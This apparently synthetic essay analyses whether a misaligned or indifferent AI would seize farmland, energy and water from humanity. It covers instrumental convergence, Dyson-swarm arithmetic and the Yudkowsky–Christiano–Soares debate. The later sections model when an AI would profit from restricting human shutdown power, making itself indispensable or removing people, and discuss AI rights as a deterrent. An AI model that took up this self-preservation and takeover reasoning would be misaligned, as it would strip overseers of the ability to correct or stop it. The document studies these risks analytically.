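A system with no concern for people and no scruples about force still needs a reason to take more than it could get peacefully. Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that most goals don't supply one. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals, and on one common view, promoting a goal means making it more likely. The difficulty is to say what it has to be more likely *than*. Comparing each action with doing nothing won't work. If a job applicant will be hired only if he does nothing, then doing nothing promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin's solution is to compare each action with a specific alternative:

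Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if P(goal | A) > P(goal | B).

Harmless facts can sound alarming when the alternative is left out. Whatever a man called Brett wants, he is almost always more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This is no reason to fear Brett unless those are likely to be his only choices.

Sharadin finds the same fault in Bostrom's argument. For almost any goal, acquiring extreme resources is better than acquiring none, but that matters only if a system has to choose between the two. The much more worrying claim, that extreme resources are better than moderate ones for almost any goal, is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million. Bostrom's point about certainty implies that the $1 million might still help a little, but Sharadin suspects that dangerous reasons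 of this kind are usually extremely weak.

His argument is harder to make for open-ended goals. He allows that extreme resources may be more useful to have for such a goal, but denies that they are generally better to pursue. He would happily own many millions of dollars, but would rather not spend his life chasing them. Pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones, and some ways of failing are devastating. The paperclip maker discussed earlier held back for the same reason, because it risked being shut down. Such a risk gives a system good reason for restraint only if people can still defeat it, not if it could take the land easily.

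Here too, whether the earlier paperclip maker had a reason to take the farm depends on the alternative. It had no reason to take the farm instead of the more productive desert plot, but it did have a reason to take both plots rather than the desert alone.

Sharadin suggests that people could keep agents out of all-or-nothing choices by guaranteeing every agent, including artificial ones, a basic income of moderate resources. That income would satisfy a system that wanted some gum, but a system that wanted as many paperclips as possible would spend it on wire and still have a use for the farm.

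## What human food production uses and what sparing it would cost

The more an AI system would lose by leaving farms alone, the more concern for people it would need to do so. In the paperclip examples, that loss was in invented units. Farming's real use of land, water and energy is well documented, and we can compare it with the other resources a powerful system could reach.

### The land, water and energy in farming

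According to *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025), from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), agricultural land covered 4.8 billion hectares (48 million square kilometres) in 2023, more than a third of the world's land. Crops took up 1.6 billion hectares and pasture 3.2 billion. Forests covered 4.05 billion hectares, and the remaining 4.15 billion included deserts, glaciers, barren land and built-up areas.

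Farms also take most of the fresh water that people withdraw from rivers and aquifers. *AQUASTAT Water Data Snapshot 2025* (Hernández Lagana and Mejias Moreno, 2025) puts total withdrawals at 3,855 cubic kilometres in 2022, with 71% going to agriculture. Agriculture's share is about 2,740 cubic kilometres a year, or some 930 litres per person per day, and most of it is used for irrigation. This is about 6% of the world's renewable fresh water, but shortages are local. In Southern Asia, agriculture takes 91% of withdrawals. An AI system with plenty of energy could replace any water it took from farms. If desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes 3 kilowatt-hours, replacing all of agriculture's withdrawals would take just under 1 terawatt (a trillion watts), not counting the energy to pump the water inland.

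The food itself contains about as much energy. FAO put the world's food supply in 2021 at 2,978 kilocalories per person per day, for 7.86 billion people. A kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and a day is 86,400 seconds, so

2,978 × 4,184 / 86,400 ≈ 144 watts per person

144 watts × 7.86 billion people ≈ 1.13 terawatts.

The food supply had risen slightly by 2023, to 3,016 kilocalories per person a day, according to FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023*. This includes food that people throw away. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need roughly 0.8 terawatts. The crops contain more energy than the food supply does, because animals eat about 35% of the world's cereals and people eat 45% directly.

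Sunlight is far more plentiful. The Sun emits about 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. Earth, with radius R and at distance d from the Sun, blocks a disc of area πR² out of a sphere of area 4πd², so its share is

πR² / 4πd² = (6,371 km / (2 × 149.6 million km))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or 4.5 parts in 10 billion. That comes to about 174,000 terawatts. Spread over the whole globe, day and night, it averages 341 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere, and about half of it reaches the ground. The figures for farmland below assume 170 watts per square metre.

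| Flow of energy | Terawatts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Human food supply | 1.1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Sunlight reaching cropland | 2,700 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| Sunlight reaching all farmland | 8,200 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Sunlight Earth intercepts | 174,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The Sun's whole output | 385,000,000,000,000 | 1 |

The first two rows differ by a factor of about 2,400, so farming is a very inefficient use of sunlight for a system that doesn't need to eat. A system that took over the world's cropland would do so almost entirely for the sunlight and space rather than the terawatt of food. Solar panels that covered all the cropland and converted 20% of the light would generate about 540 terawatts, roughly 30 times humanity's current energy use.

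### A gap in front of Earth

The last row of the table is the basis for a common argument that people have little to fear. A superintelligence could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson swarm). Leaving a gap large enough to keep Earth sunlit would reduce the energy it collected by 4.5 parts in 10 billion.

Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that giving up even a tiny share of its resources is still a loss to an agent that gains nothing in return. Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and 4.54 parts in 10 billion of that is $77.18. He could easily give a stranger $77, but his wealth doesn't mean he will want to. The size of the solar system likewise gives an AI no reason to want to spare what people need. Yudkowsky adds that people couldn't count on earning the $77 through trade either. Whether they could depends on wages and land rents.

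Several of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that Arnault does give to charity. Yudkowsky answers that if Arnault gave $77 each to random causes, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that. This is a good reply if humanity's survival is just one possible cause among trillions, but it is weaker if an AI system would have some particular reason to notice the civilisation that built it.

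Yudkowsky's narrow point that abundance alone doesn't protect Earth seems right, and it agrees with Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about regions an agent is indifferent to. But the gain from taking Earth's sunlight is small enough to be outweighed very easily. A system that already had the rest of the Sun's output would refuse Earth's share if taking it carried more than about a 1-in-2.2-billion chance of losing everything else. Likewise, a slight dislike of people, or a slight risk in leaving them alive, would be a stronger reason to act against them than the sunlight.

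The figure of 4.5 parts in 10 billion also assumes that the gap follows Earth exactly. According to one forum estimate, collectors in fixed orbits would have to leave a whole ring open because Earth moves around the Sun, and the ring would take up about 4 parts in 100,000 of the swarm. This is because Earth looks 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ radians wide from the Sun, and a band of that width around a sphere covers a fraction of the surface equal to half its width in radians, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁵.

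The forum estimate's arithmetic is right for a point-sized Sun, but the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so the gap wouldn't keep Earth lit. If the swarm orbited at Mercury's distance, only a thin strip of the Sun would be visible from Earth through the gap, and Earth would get about 0.7% of its normal light. A gap wide enough to show the whole Sun all year would take up about 0.7% of the swarm, more than 170 times the forum estimate.

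Collectors in ordinary orbits couldn't leave the ring open. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane that passes through the Sun, so a collector either stays in the plane of Earth's orbit or crosses it twice per orbit. The collectors would have to turn edge-on whenever they came between Earth and any part of the Sun, or use the pressure of sunlight to hover. If they turned edge-on only when necessary, about 1.4 parts in 100,000 of the Sun's light would pass through at any moment. On Yudkowsky's scale, that is $2.3 million instead of $77. To bring the lost energy back down to about $77, the system would have to build more collectors beyond Earth's orbit, which could catch nearly all the light that missed Earth.

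The system would also have to manage the swarm's waste heat, because whatever the collectors power eventually gives off the energy again as infrared radiation. If a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared, which crops can't use to grow. If a gap in the swarm let in sunlight as well, Earth would receive roughly twice as much energy as it does now and would warm by around 50 degrees Celsius or more. Sparing Earth's farms would therefore mean letting sunlight through and aiming the waste heat elsewhere for as long as people needed to eat. This would take only a small share of the resources of a system that controlled a star, but the system would have to do it deliberately.

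### When Earth is the nearest source

An AI system would have to build up to using the Sun's whole output, probably starting from Earth. Until then, Earth would make up a much larger share of what it could reach.

Suppose a system starts with 1 terawatt of power and keeps doubling its supply. After five doublings it has 32 terawatts, and covering the world's cropland with solar panels would add 540 more, multiplying its supply by about 18. After 48 doublings it has most of the Sun's output, and the same panels would add about 2 parts in a trillion. The argument that Earth is too small to bother with therefore applies late in this process, but people would first have to survive the early stage, when using their cropland would greatly increase the system's power.

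In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points to another early source of energy, the living matter on Earth's surface. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy that a collector of the same size gets from a day's sunlight, but warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. A day's sunlight at 170 watts per square metre is about 15 megajoules, so his estimate implies about 150 megajoules per square metre, or about 9 kilograms of dry plant matter at 17 megajoules per kilogram. That is believable for woodland. A ripe wheat field might hold 1.5 kilograms per square metre, which would release about 25 megajoules, less than two days' sunlight.

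The system can also burn the crop only once. Solar panels on the wheat field that convert 20% of the light would collect as much energy in nine days as burning the crop releases, and they would keep collecting it. Even if all the land in FAO's statistics held as much energy as Soares suggests, the total would be about 2 × 10²² joules, which the Sun emits in 50 microseconds.

Soares doesn't think this comparison matters, because an indifferent system can take both, as he and Benson-Tilsen argued. He adds that the extra energy could speed up the system's thinking or its space probes, letting it reach galaxies that the universe's expansion would otherwise carry out of range. This gives the system a reason to burn the crops for fuel, unless collecting them slows down something more useful. For a system in a hurry, sending harvesters across a continent for two days' worth of sunlight might well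 cause such a delay.

A system could also ruin farming without wanting anything that farms contain. Nearly all the energy that machines use on Earth ends up as heat, and the planet can lose more heat only by getting warmer. Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight it intercepts and absorbs the other 122,000 terawatts. The power a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a 1% increase in heat requires about a quarter of a per cent increase in temperature. Seen from space, Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin, which gives

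0.01 × 255 / 4 ≈ 0.6 degrees.

This leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour, which would probably make the warming worse.

| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Terawatts | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,220 | 0.6 °C |
| 10% | 12,200 | 6 °C |
| 100% | 122,000 | 48 °C |

Humanity uses about 18 terawatts, so the figure in the first row is nearly 70 times present use. But the system that started with 1 terawatt would be close to that figure after ten doublings, and after four more it would have warmed the planet by about 8 degrees. If its power use doubled every year, farmers would have four years between a warming they might adapt to and one that would devastate harvests.

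The limit applies to nuclear fission, fusion and power beamed down from space, because these add heat that wouldn't otherwise be there. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, and add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover. The sources of power that need the least land therefore heat the planet most, so an AI system that used them to spare farmland could still make that land too hot to grow wheat.

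In a comment on Soares's post, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he considers this kind of damage much more important than a Dyson swarm, and more intuitively plausible. He expects that a system developing as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat with industrial by-products and incidentally kill a lot of people.

### Deserts and orbit

Farmland isn't an obvious place to put the machines, even early on. The FAO counts 4,150 million hectares of deserts, glaciers, barren and built-up land, more than two and a half times the area of the world's cropland. If a quarter of that were usable desert, solar panels there would generate about 350 terawatts on the assumptions above, nearly 20 times what humanity uses. Deserts are also less cloudy than farmland and have fewer people who might object.

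Farmland is mostly level and tends to lie near water, roads, power lines and cities, where an AI system that still depended on human industry would want to build. These advantages would matter most at the start, when the system needed only a small area, and less once it could build its own roads and power lines. A few large industrial sites on good soil would hurt the farmers who lived there without threatening the world's food supply.

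Space becomes more attractive as a system grows. Above the atmosphere near Earth, a panel facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, eight times the average on the ground, with no weather and, in a suitable orbit, no night. The larger advantage is that machines in orbit can radiate heat away without warming the planet. Generating 100,000 terawatts with reactors on Earth would make the planet some 40 degrees hotter. Even a system that cared nothing for crops would have reason to avoid this, because its own equipment would have to work in that heat.

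Farmland is in the most danger, from both solar panels and heat, when a system uses very roughly a few hundred to tens of thousands of terawatts. In that range, it would have outgrown the deserts but might not yet have moved most of its industry into space. How long this period would last depends on how quickly the system could build in orbit, which nobody knows. If launching the first factories is easy, the system might pass through the whole range with its ground-based power supply still small, but if launching is hard, it would have good reason to extract all it could from Earth first.

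As with the desert plot in the earlier example, though, better sites in deserts and space would keep AI systems from taking farmland only until those sites ran out.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano accepts that an indifferent system might use people's resources, but thinks complete indifference is unlikely. He guesses that killing humans would gain an AI something like one part in a billion to one part in a trillion of its eventual resources. He thinks the largest drawback of sparing people would be delay, and guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow the system's expansion by more like a month than a year. A month is less than one part in 10 billion of a billion years.

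He argues that if the stakes are that low, even a tiny preference about humans would outweigh the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most human societies would spend much more than that to protect the environment or respect gods they don't believe in. The researcher Carl Shulman agreed with this comment "approximately in full". He added that people might also be worth keeping for trade or science, or because of uncertainty about how other powerful beings would react.

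The conclusion depends on the loss being that small. A system that discounted the future by 5% a year would lose about 0.4% of everything it valued by waiting a month, which is about 4,000 times what a concern for people worth one part in a million would justify. Competition also increases the loss. Christiano points out that going a few days faster hardly changes the total resources available to a society of AI systems, but could greatly increase one system's share.

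For this reason he isn't very reassured. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, and considers three causes more likely than indifference. Powerful systems might fight each other and take whatever they needed to win, weaker ones might kill people while taking over, and some might have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

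Soares replies that getting a system to care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. He says his post was only about systems that don't care at all. But he thinks it moderately likely that a system would care a little about something *like* humans. He expects such a system to build an improved imitation of them, much as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign animals so that they no longer suffered.

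Christiano and Soares continued the argument under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano's evidence is that humans care slightly about what other creatures want, even creatures too weak to help or harm them. Soares doubts that humans care in quite this way. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become something he thought better. By the same reasoning, an AI's willingness to use a trillionth of its resources for people wouldn't help them if it always had a slightly better use for those resources. Christiano answers that someone who is kind in the ordinary sense would notice that the fish hated the plan and try something else.

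Yudkowsky thinks kindness came from a long list of accidents in human history. In Christiano's summary, these include our need to trade favours and our habit of understanding others through empathy, and a trained system would have essentially no chance of repeating them. Christiano argues instead that if ten separate things each made humans kinder, other minds probably have some sources of kindness as well. He also notes that developers train AI systems to imitate people and reward the systems for seeming kind.

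This part of the debate rests on very little evidence. Humans are only one example, and a poor guide to minds that develop differently, but they make it hard to be confident that a system's concern for people would be below one part in a trillion. During the exchange, Soares moved slightly in Christiano's direction, towards the view that a misaligned system might keep people alive and warp them.

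A system that cared slightly about humans could also care in a harmful way. A commenter asked why a system with a trace of kindness would not also have a trace of other human tastes, such as enjoying its enemies' suffering. Christiano replied that this was entirely possible, and that he was arguing only against the claim that a system wouldn't care what happened to humans either way.

Minimal concern for people would protect their lives better than their farming. Suppose a system cares just enough to keep everyone alive and fed, and can convert electricity into food at 10% efficiency. Feeding the world would take about 11 terawatts, while solar panels on the world's cropland would generate 540. If the system took the cropland and delivered meals, it would gain 529 terawatts and nobody would starve. It would leave the cropland to farmers only if it also cared about people being able to grow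 their own food, or if 529 terawatts were too little to be worth the trouble.

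## Whether humans who can feed themselves would be a threat

People could still switch off an AI system that took the cropland and delivered everyone's meals, compete with it for resources or build another AI system to oppose it. The argument that humans would be a threat rests on these abilities, so it applies even if the system has no use for land.

### Why a system might want to prevent opposition

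*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) contains one strong statement of this motive. It examines the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. The paper sets out an argument for this hypothesis that includes the taking route. Under the same argument, people would be likely to object even to disruption they could survive, so wiping them out before they resisted could be useful to the system.

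In this version, humans are a threat partly because they object to the system destroying things they value. A system that left their surroundings alone would have less opposition to prevent. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and they don't estimate how far a system would have to pursue its goal before it became dangerous. They suspect that a model detailed enough to test the argument might be extremely hard to analyse.

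*The Veto Variable* makes an argument that applies even without such a disruption. It starts from people's power to stop or change a system at any time and for any reason, including caution, fear and boredom. The system's expected loss from this power is the chance that people use it multiplied by what the system would lose if they did, so lowering that chance benefits the system, all else being equal.

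The argument applies only if the system sees human intervention purely as interference. A system that was unsure of its goal, or that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes, could do better if humans controlled the off switch. Even when the argument applies, the author concedes that it shows an incentive of unknown size and doesn't predict what the system will do. People also may not be the largest danger to a long project, since hardware failures and rival machines threaten it too. If a system behaves so well that people rarely have reason to intervene, it has almost nothing to gain by restricting them. The author revised the paper over 45 rounds of criticism from AI models and doesn't present this as peer review, but the paper's central step is simple enough to check by hand.

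### From controlling people to starving them

Limiting what people can do to an AI system is a much narrower aim than depriving them of food. Most farmers have no way to shut down a data centre, and the engineers who could may never have grown food. *The Veto Variable* assumes, as an order-of-magnitude figure, that the leading AI laboratories and their regulators employ about 20,000 people between them, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. If only those people could stop the system, it would have reason to restrict about one person in 400,000. Building a rival system takes chips, electricity and expertise, and food matters only because the builders have to eat.

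Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect governments to side with a company whose AI system resisted shutdown. The system might then treat anyone who could join the conflict against it, possibly all of humanity, as an opponent. They add that a partial victory would be risky because the losing side could regroup and strike back. That risk gives the system a reason to disempower people permanently, though not necessarily to stop them farming.

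An AI system would have reason to starve people only if it gained more by doing so than by restricting them in ways that left them fed. Suppose human interference would set the system back 100 units and has a 5% chance of happening, for an expected loss of 5 units. If restrictions that leave everyone fed cut the chance to 1%, they reduce the expected loss by 4 units. Destroying the food supply as well could reduce it by at most 1 more, but the system would face far more desperate resistance and lose whatever those people had been doing for it. Starvation would make sense only if the milder restrictions left a large risk.

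Self-sufficiency might still matter to the system, because people who grow their own food can hold out against it for longer than people who rely on it for meals. But a system that wanted people to rely on it would have to keep feeding them. *The Veto Variable* calls this kind of response "indispensability", in which the system makes itself so useful that people would hurt themselves by switching it off. The paper points to an early version in E. M. Forster's fiction, where a Machine keeps people alive and supplied until they can no longer do without it.

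In farming, the threat motive gives a system a better reason to replace human food production than to ruin it. People in a city that got all its meals from one system would hesitate to shut that system down, especially if none of them remembered how to farm. Even a system that valued human welfare might see an advantage in this dependence. The paper argues that valuing human welfare would rule out destroying people, but not managing the few who could shut the system down.

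### When removing people would pay

Suppose a system did consider removing people altogether. If the attempt were certain to work, it would pay only if

chance of interference × loss from interference > cost of conflict + benefit humans provide.

With a 0.05 chance of interference and a loss of 100, the left side is 5. If the system would lose 2 in the conflict and people provide a benefit of 10, the right side is 12, so removing people would leave the system worse off. If the benefit falls to 1, the right side is 3, and removing them would leave it better off. The result changes because the system needs people less, while its goal and its attitude to them stay the same.

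No real attempt would be certain to work, and *The Veto Variable* points out that a failed one is the surest way to provoke a shutdown. Suppose the system's project is worth 100 if nobody interferes and nothing if people shut it down. If the chance of interference is v, leaving people alone is worth 100 × (1 − v) on average. An attempt at removal that succeeds with probability q, and otherwise ends in shutdown, is worth

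q × (100 − benefit humans provide) − 2.

The table shows how high q must be before the attempt is the better choice.

| Chance of interference if the system behaves | Humans provide 10 | Humans provide 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never pays | 98% |
| 50% | 58% | 53% |
| 95% | 8% | 7% |

In the top left cell, the system would lose 10 by doing without people and save only 5, so removing them would leave it worse off even if doing so took no effort and was certain to work. In the top right, it would need to be almost sure of winning for an attempt to be worthwhile. In the bottom row, it has very little to lose because people will probably shut it down anyway, so even an attempt that is unlikely to succeed becomes worth making.

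Deterrence therefore works best when people rarely interfere with a system that behaves and reliably stop one that attacks. A general readiness to shut systems down could make matters worse, since it would move the system down the table. The threat of a severe response does not deter a system that is sure its attack will succeed. The comparison also covers only one decision, and a system that decided this year that removing people was not worthwhile could work on needing them less and reconsider later.

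*The Veto Variable* observes that employees and companies are in a similar position with respect to their bosses and regulators. They almost never try to destroy those bosses or regulators, because they would probably fail and would lose nearly everything they depend on. Instead, they lobby, withhold information and make themselves hard to replace. This suggests that a system in the top row would turn to quiet influence long before violence. The comparison is less reassuring about the distant future, because no company has ever been able to do without the rest of society.

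### How long machines would need people

AI systems run on electricity and on chips that wear out, and people do much of the work of making, powering and repairing the machines. At present, then, any long project an AI system pursued would lose nearly all its value without humans. *The Veto Variable* predicts that AI systems will depend less on people as they become more capable.

How quickly it would shrink is uncertain. Salib and Goldstein say people are still much better at most tasks that involve handling complicated physical objects, such as folding laundry, but don't expect this general advantage to last very long. People could keep their advantage in particular jobs for longer, because training data may be hard to get or robots may remain clumsier than human hands. Neither paper gives a date.

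Suppose the benefit halves every three years. If it starts at 100, meaning the system could achieve nothing without people, it takes about 15 years to fall below 3, the break-even point for a removal that is certain to work. If it starts at 10, that takes about five years, so ten times as much dependence delays the break-even point by only ten years.

The benefit people provide may not decline steadily, though. If making chips takes a hundred essential steps and machines can do 99 of them, a system that lost its human workers would still get no new chips. The benefit could stay near 100 for decades and then collapse when machines mastered the last step. People would be well protected until then, but they might get little warning. A system could do without people sooner if it could finish its project before its existing chips failed, because it would need no new ones.

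The system would also need only some humans as workers. If 50 million people could keep its mines, factories and power stations running, they would be about 0.6% of the population. The number needed might be far larger, because the workers would need food, families and teachers, and many others to supply them. But the system could have little use for everyone else. Those people would then be safe mainly because attacking them would start a conflict, particularly with the workers, who might refuse to serve a machine that was starving their relatives. The system would have reason to keep its workers fed, but it could do so without leaving them any farms.

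### A game of attack or trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some legal rights so that people become more useful and less dangerous to them. They start from present law, under which an AI system is property that its owner may delete or retrain at will. The owner has strong commercial reasons to do so if the system's goals differ from the owner's. A system with such goals can expect this and so has reason to strike first.

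In one model, humans and AI systems are the two players in a game, and each either attacks the other or ignores it. Switching off or retraining a system counts as a human attack, while an AI attack is anything that would stop people from pursuing their own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

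The AI does better by attacking whatever humans do. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The same holds for humans, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leads to a result that is worse for both. The exact numbers don't matter as long as they keep the same order. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit the situation, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

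Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects to be shut down. This is the bottom row of the earlier table.

A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose it gives an AI system 1,500 instead of 0 for obeying while people exploit it, and people get 3,500. The system now prefers obeying to attacking, and people prefer exploiting it to ignoring it, so there is no war. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement would fail. People would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the system. People might also withdraw the right later. And if they expected AI systems to grow stronger, they would have reason to attack while they could still win.

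Salib and Goldstein prefer giving AI systems the rights companies have to make contracts, own property and sue over harm. A system could then agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time. Property rights would stop anyone from confiscating what it earned, and the right to sue would stop people from getting better terms by threatening to destroy it.

In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, and the players can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, so peace is then more profitable for both. In the removal inequality, trade raises the benefit humans provide, and reliable rights lower the chance that humans interfere.

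There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results concern groups that couldn't easily do without each other's goods or take them by force, so they may not apply to an AI system that could do both.

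### Whether the peace would hold

Peace in this model depends on trust, even after trade becomes profitable. A player who expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. If the total from trade is 5,001, trading is the better choice only if a player is at least 99.9% sure that the other will keep the peace. If the total is 10,000, being about 17% sure is enough. Larger gains from trade would therefore make peace much sturdier, because it could survive more doubt about what the other player will do.

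The players also have to care about the distant future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That holds only if the discounting is very mild. If each trade counted for less than 99.94% as much as the one before, even an endless series of them would be worth less than 5,000. Salib and Goldstein do say that the game must have no fixed end, since otherwise each side would have reason to attack just before the end.

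Their argument is weakest when one side is much stronger. They limit it to systems of "moderate power", with roughly human-level abilities, and accept that a far more powerful system might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. The game understates this problem because it ends after an attack and the winner gets only 5,000, whereas a real winner could go on producing. If the AI could make 1 unit per round on its own after winning, trade would take 2,500 rounds to catch up. If it could make 3 or more, trade would never catch up, and the case for peace would depend on the risk of losing.

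People could try to make victory more damaging for AI systems. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein raise the possibility of a "dead hand" arrangement that would destroy resources the systems value if they took over. In the removal example with a benefit of 1, increasing the system's loss in a conflict from 2 to 5 would make removal unprofitable. But the system would have to believe that the arrangement would work, and people would have to accept the risk of setting it off by accident.

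The two sides could not rely on a treaty either. Salib and Goldstein point out that an agreement not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because after a breach there might be no courts left and nobody to sue. Their proposal instead relies on courts to enforce small bargains, which works while the state is stronger than whoever breaks the contract. A system that could overpower the state would keep its bargains only as long as that suited it. Bostrom suggested that such a system could in principle bind itself by adopting a final goal of keeping its promises, but people would need a way to check that it had done so.

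The long-run case for peace also depends on human work staying worth paying for, which could stop being true even without a war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI system that was short of energy and better than people at every job would have strong reason to seize the world's power production and let humans "starve in the dark". Even a lasting peace wouldn't ensure that humans kept their farms, because an AI system with the right to own property could buy them.

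## Whether humans could be outbid for land, water and energy

A company that runs machines doesn't need to seize a farm if it can outbid the farmer for the land. People would then lose their fields legally, through sales and expired leases.

A common argument holds that automation would leave people no worse off because they could still produce for each other, but this assumes that they would still have land to grow food. If machines did every job in the wider economy, the people left out could still cut each other's hair, but they would need fields to grow wheat for their bread.

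### What comparative advantage guarantees

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. For example, a machine and a person could both gain by trading wheat and tools, even if the machine is better at making both.

| Output in one hour | If making wheat | If making tools |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 kg | 50 tools |
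| Person | 10 kg | 1 tool |

The machine is ten times better than the person at growing wheat and fifty times better at making tools. But it gives up only 2 kg of wheat for each tool it makes, while the person gives up 10 kg, so both gain if the person trades wheat for tools at any rate between those two. A person who splits a ten-hour day evenly between wheat and tools, without trading, ends up with 50 kg of wheat and 5 tools. If the person grows wheat all day and trades 40 kg of it at 4 kg per tool, the result is 60 kg and 10 tools. The machine gains as well, because it gives only 10 tools for the 40 kg, and it could make 20 tools in the time it would need to grow that much wheat.

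This would hold even if the machine were a thousand times better at both jobs. For that reason, the economics writer Noah Smith thinks people could keep well-paid work even if AI surpassed them at everything (*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, 2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026). In his example, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, and a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power would produce $2,000 as an engineer, it makes sense to use it for engineering and leave the appointment to the human.

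The principle shows that trading beats not trading, but the proceeds may still be too little to live on. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a 2025 essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, argues that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough calories. The person in the table also grew 10 kg of wheat an hour without paying for the land.

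### What a hectare can earn

Suppose a hectare yields 6 tonnes of wheat a year, which sells for $250 a tonne, or $1,500 in total. Seed, fuel and fertiliser cost $500, and the farmer's labour another $400. The remaining $600 is the most a tenant can pay in rent. If a company offers the landlord $5,000 a year to put solar panels or computers on the land, the tenant has to leave when the lease runs out, unless wheat has risen to about $983 a tonne.

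It might well rise that far. If enough fields went to machines, food would run short and its price would go up until some fields were worth farming again. High rents therefore don't empty the fields by themselves, and the outcome depends on how much people can pay to eat. An adult needs roughly 250 kg of wheat a year for energy, so the hectare can feed 24 people, and

highest rent that food can support = 24 × what each person can spend on food − $900.

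Wheat can support a higher rent than the company offers if each person can spend more than about $246 a year. It supports a rent of $23,100 if each person can spend $1,000, but only $1,500 if each can spend $100, in which case the company gets the land. Markets already leave people hungry because they can't afford enough food. About a fifth of the people in Africa are undernourished, although the world's food supply averages around 3,000 kilocalories per person a day.

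Machines could conceivably pay much more than $5,000. Under the earlier assumptions about sunlight and solar panels, a hectare covered with panels would generate about 3 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a profit of one cent per kilowatt-hour would come to $30,000. But the landlord could charge that much only if good sites were scarce. While a desert site is free, a company will pay no more for a field than it saves by not using the desert. If bringing power from the desert costs an extra $2,000 a year for each hectare of panels, the company will bid at most $2,000 a year for a hectare of farmland.

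A tenant could also lose the land to a better farmer. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that most jobs use up some valuable input, and that AI may get more from that input than a person does. On a farm, the input is the field. An AI tenant that harvested 8 tonnes and needed no wages could pay $1,500 in rent, while a human who harvested 6 tonnes and worked for nothing could pay only $1,000. The human would lose the farm, even though the land would still grow wheat and bread would probably get cheaper.

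### Tenants and owners

A farmer who owns the hectare is in a much better position. The company can't make the owner leave, so the owner can turn down $5,000 a year in rent and keep growing wheat. An owner who accepts can buy 20 tonnes of wheat at the old price, more than three times the harvest. Even at $983 a tonne, the rent buys about 5 tonnes, enough for 20 people.

This protection lasts only while courts uphold the owner's title and the owner can pay the taxes. If buyers expect a 5% return, land that earns $600 a year is worth $12,000, and land that could earn $5,000 is worth $100,000. A 1% property tax then rises from $120 to $1,000 a year. Wheat leaves $600 to pay it with, so the owner would also have to give up the $400 for labour, and a slightly higher tax would force a sale. Governments can prevent this by taxing farmland on what it earns as farmland, as many American states do.

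Owners have to buy energy and water too. If $300 of the $500 for supplies goes on fuel and fertiliser, a fourfold rise in energy prices adds $900 to the farm's expenses, wiping out the $600 and three-quarters of the farmer's pay. Smith's example for water is the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the flow and nearby households sometimes run short. In that case, farming outbids people. He also cites India in the late 1800s, where growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. In both places, he says, markets directed local resources to richer people far away.

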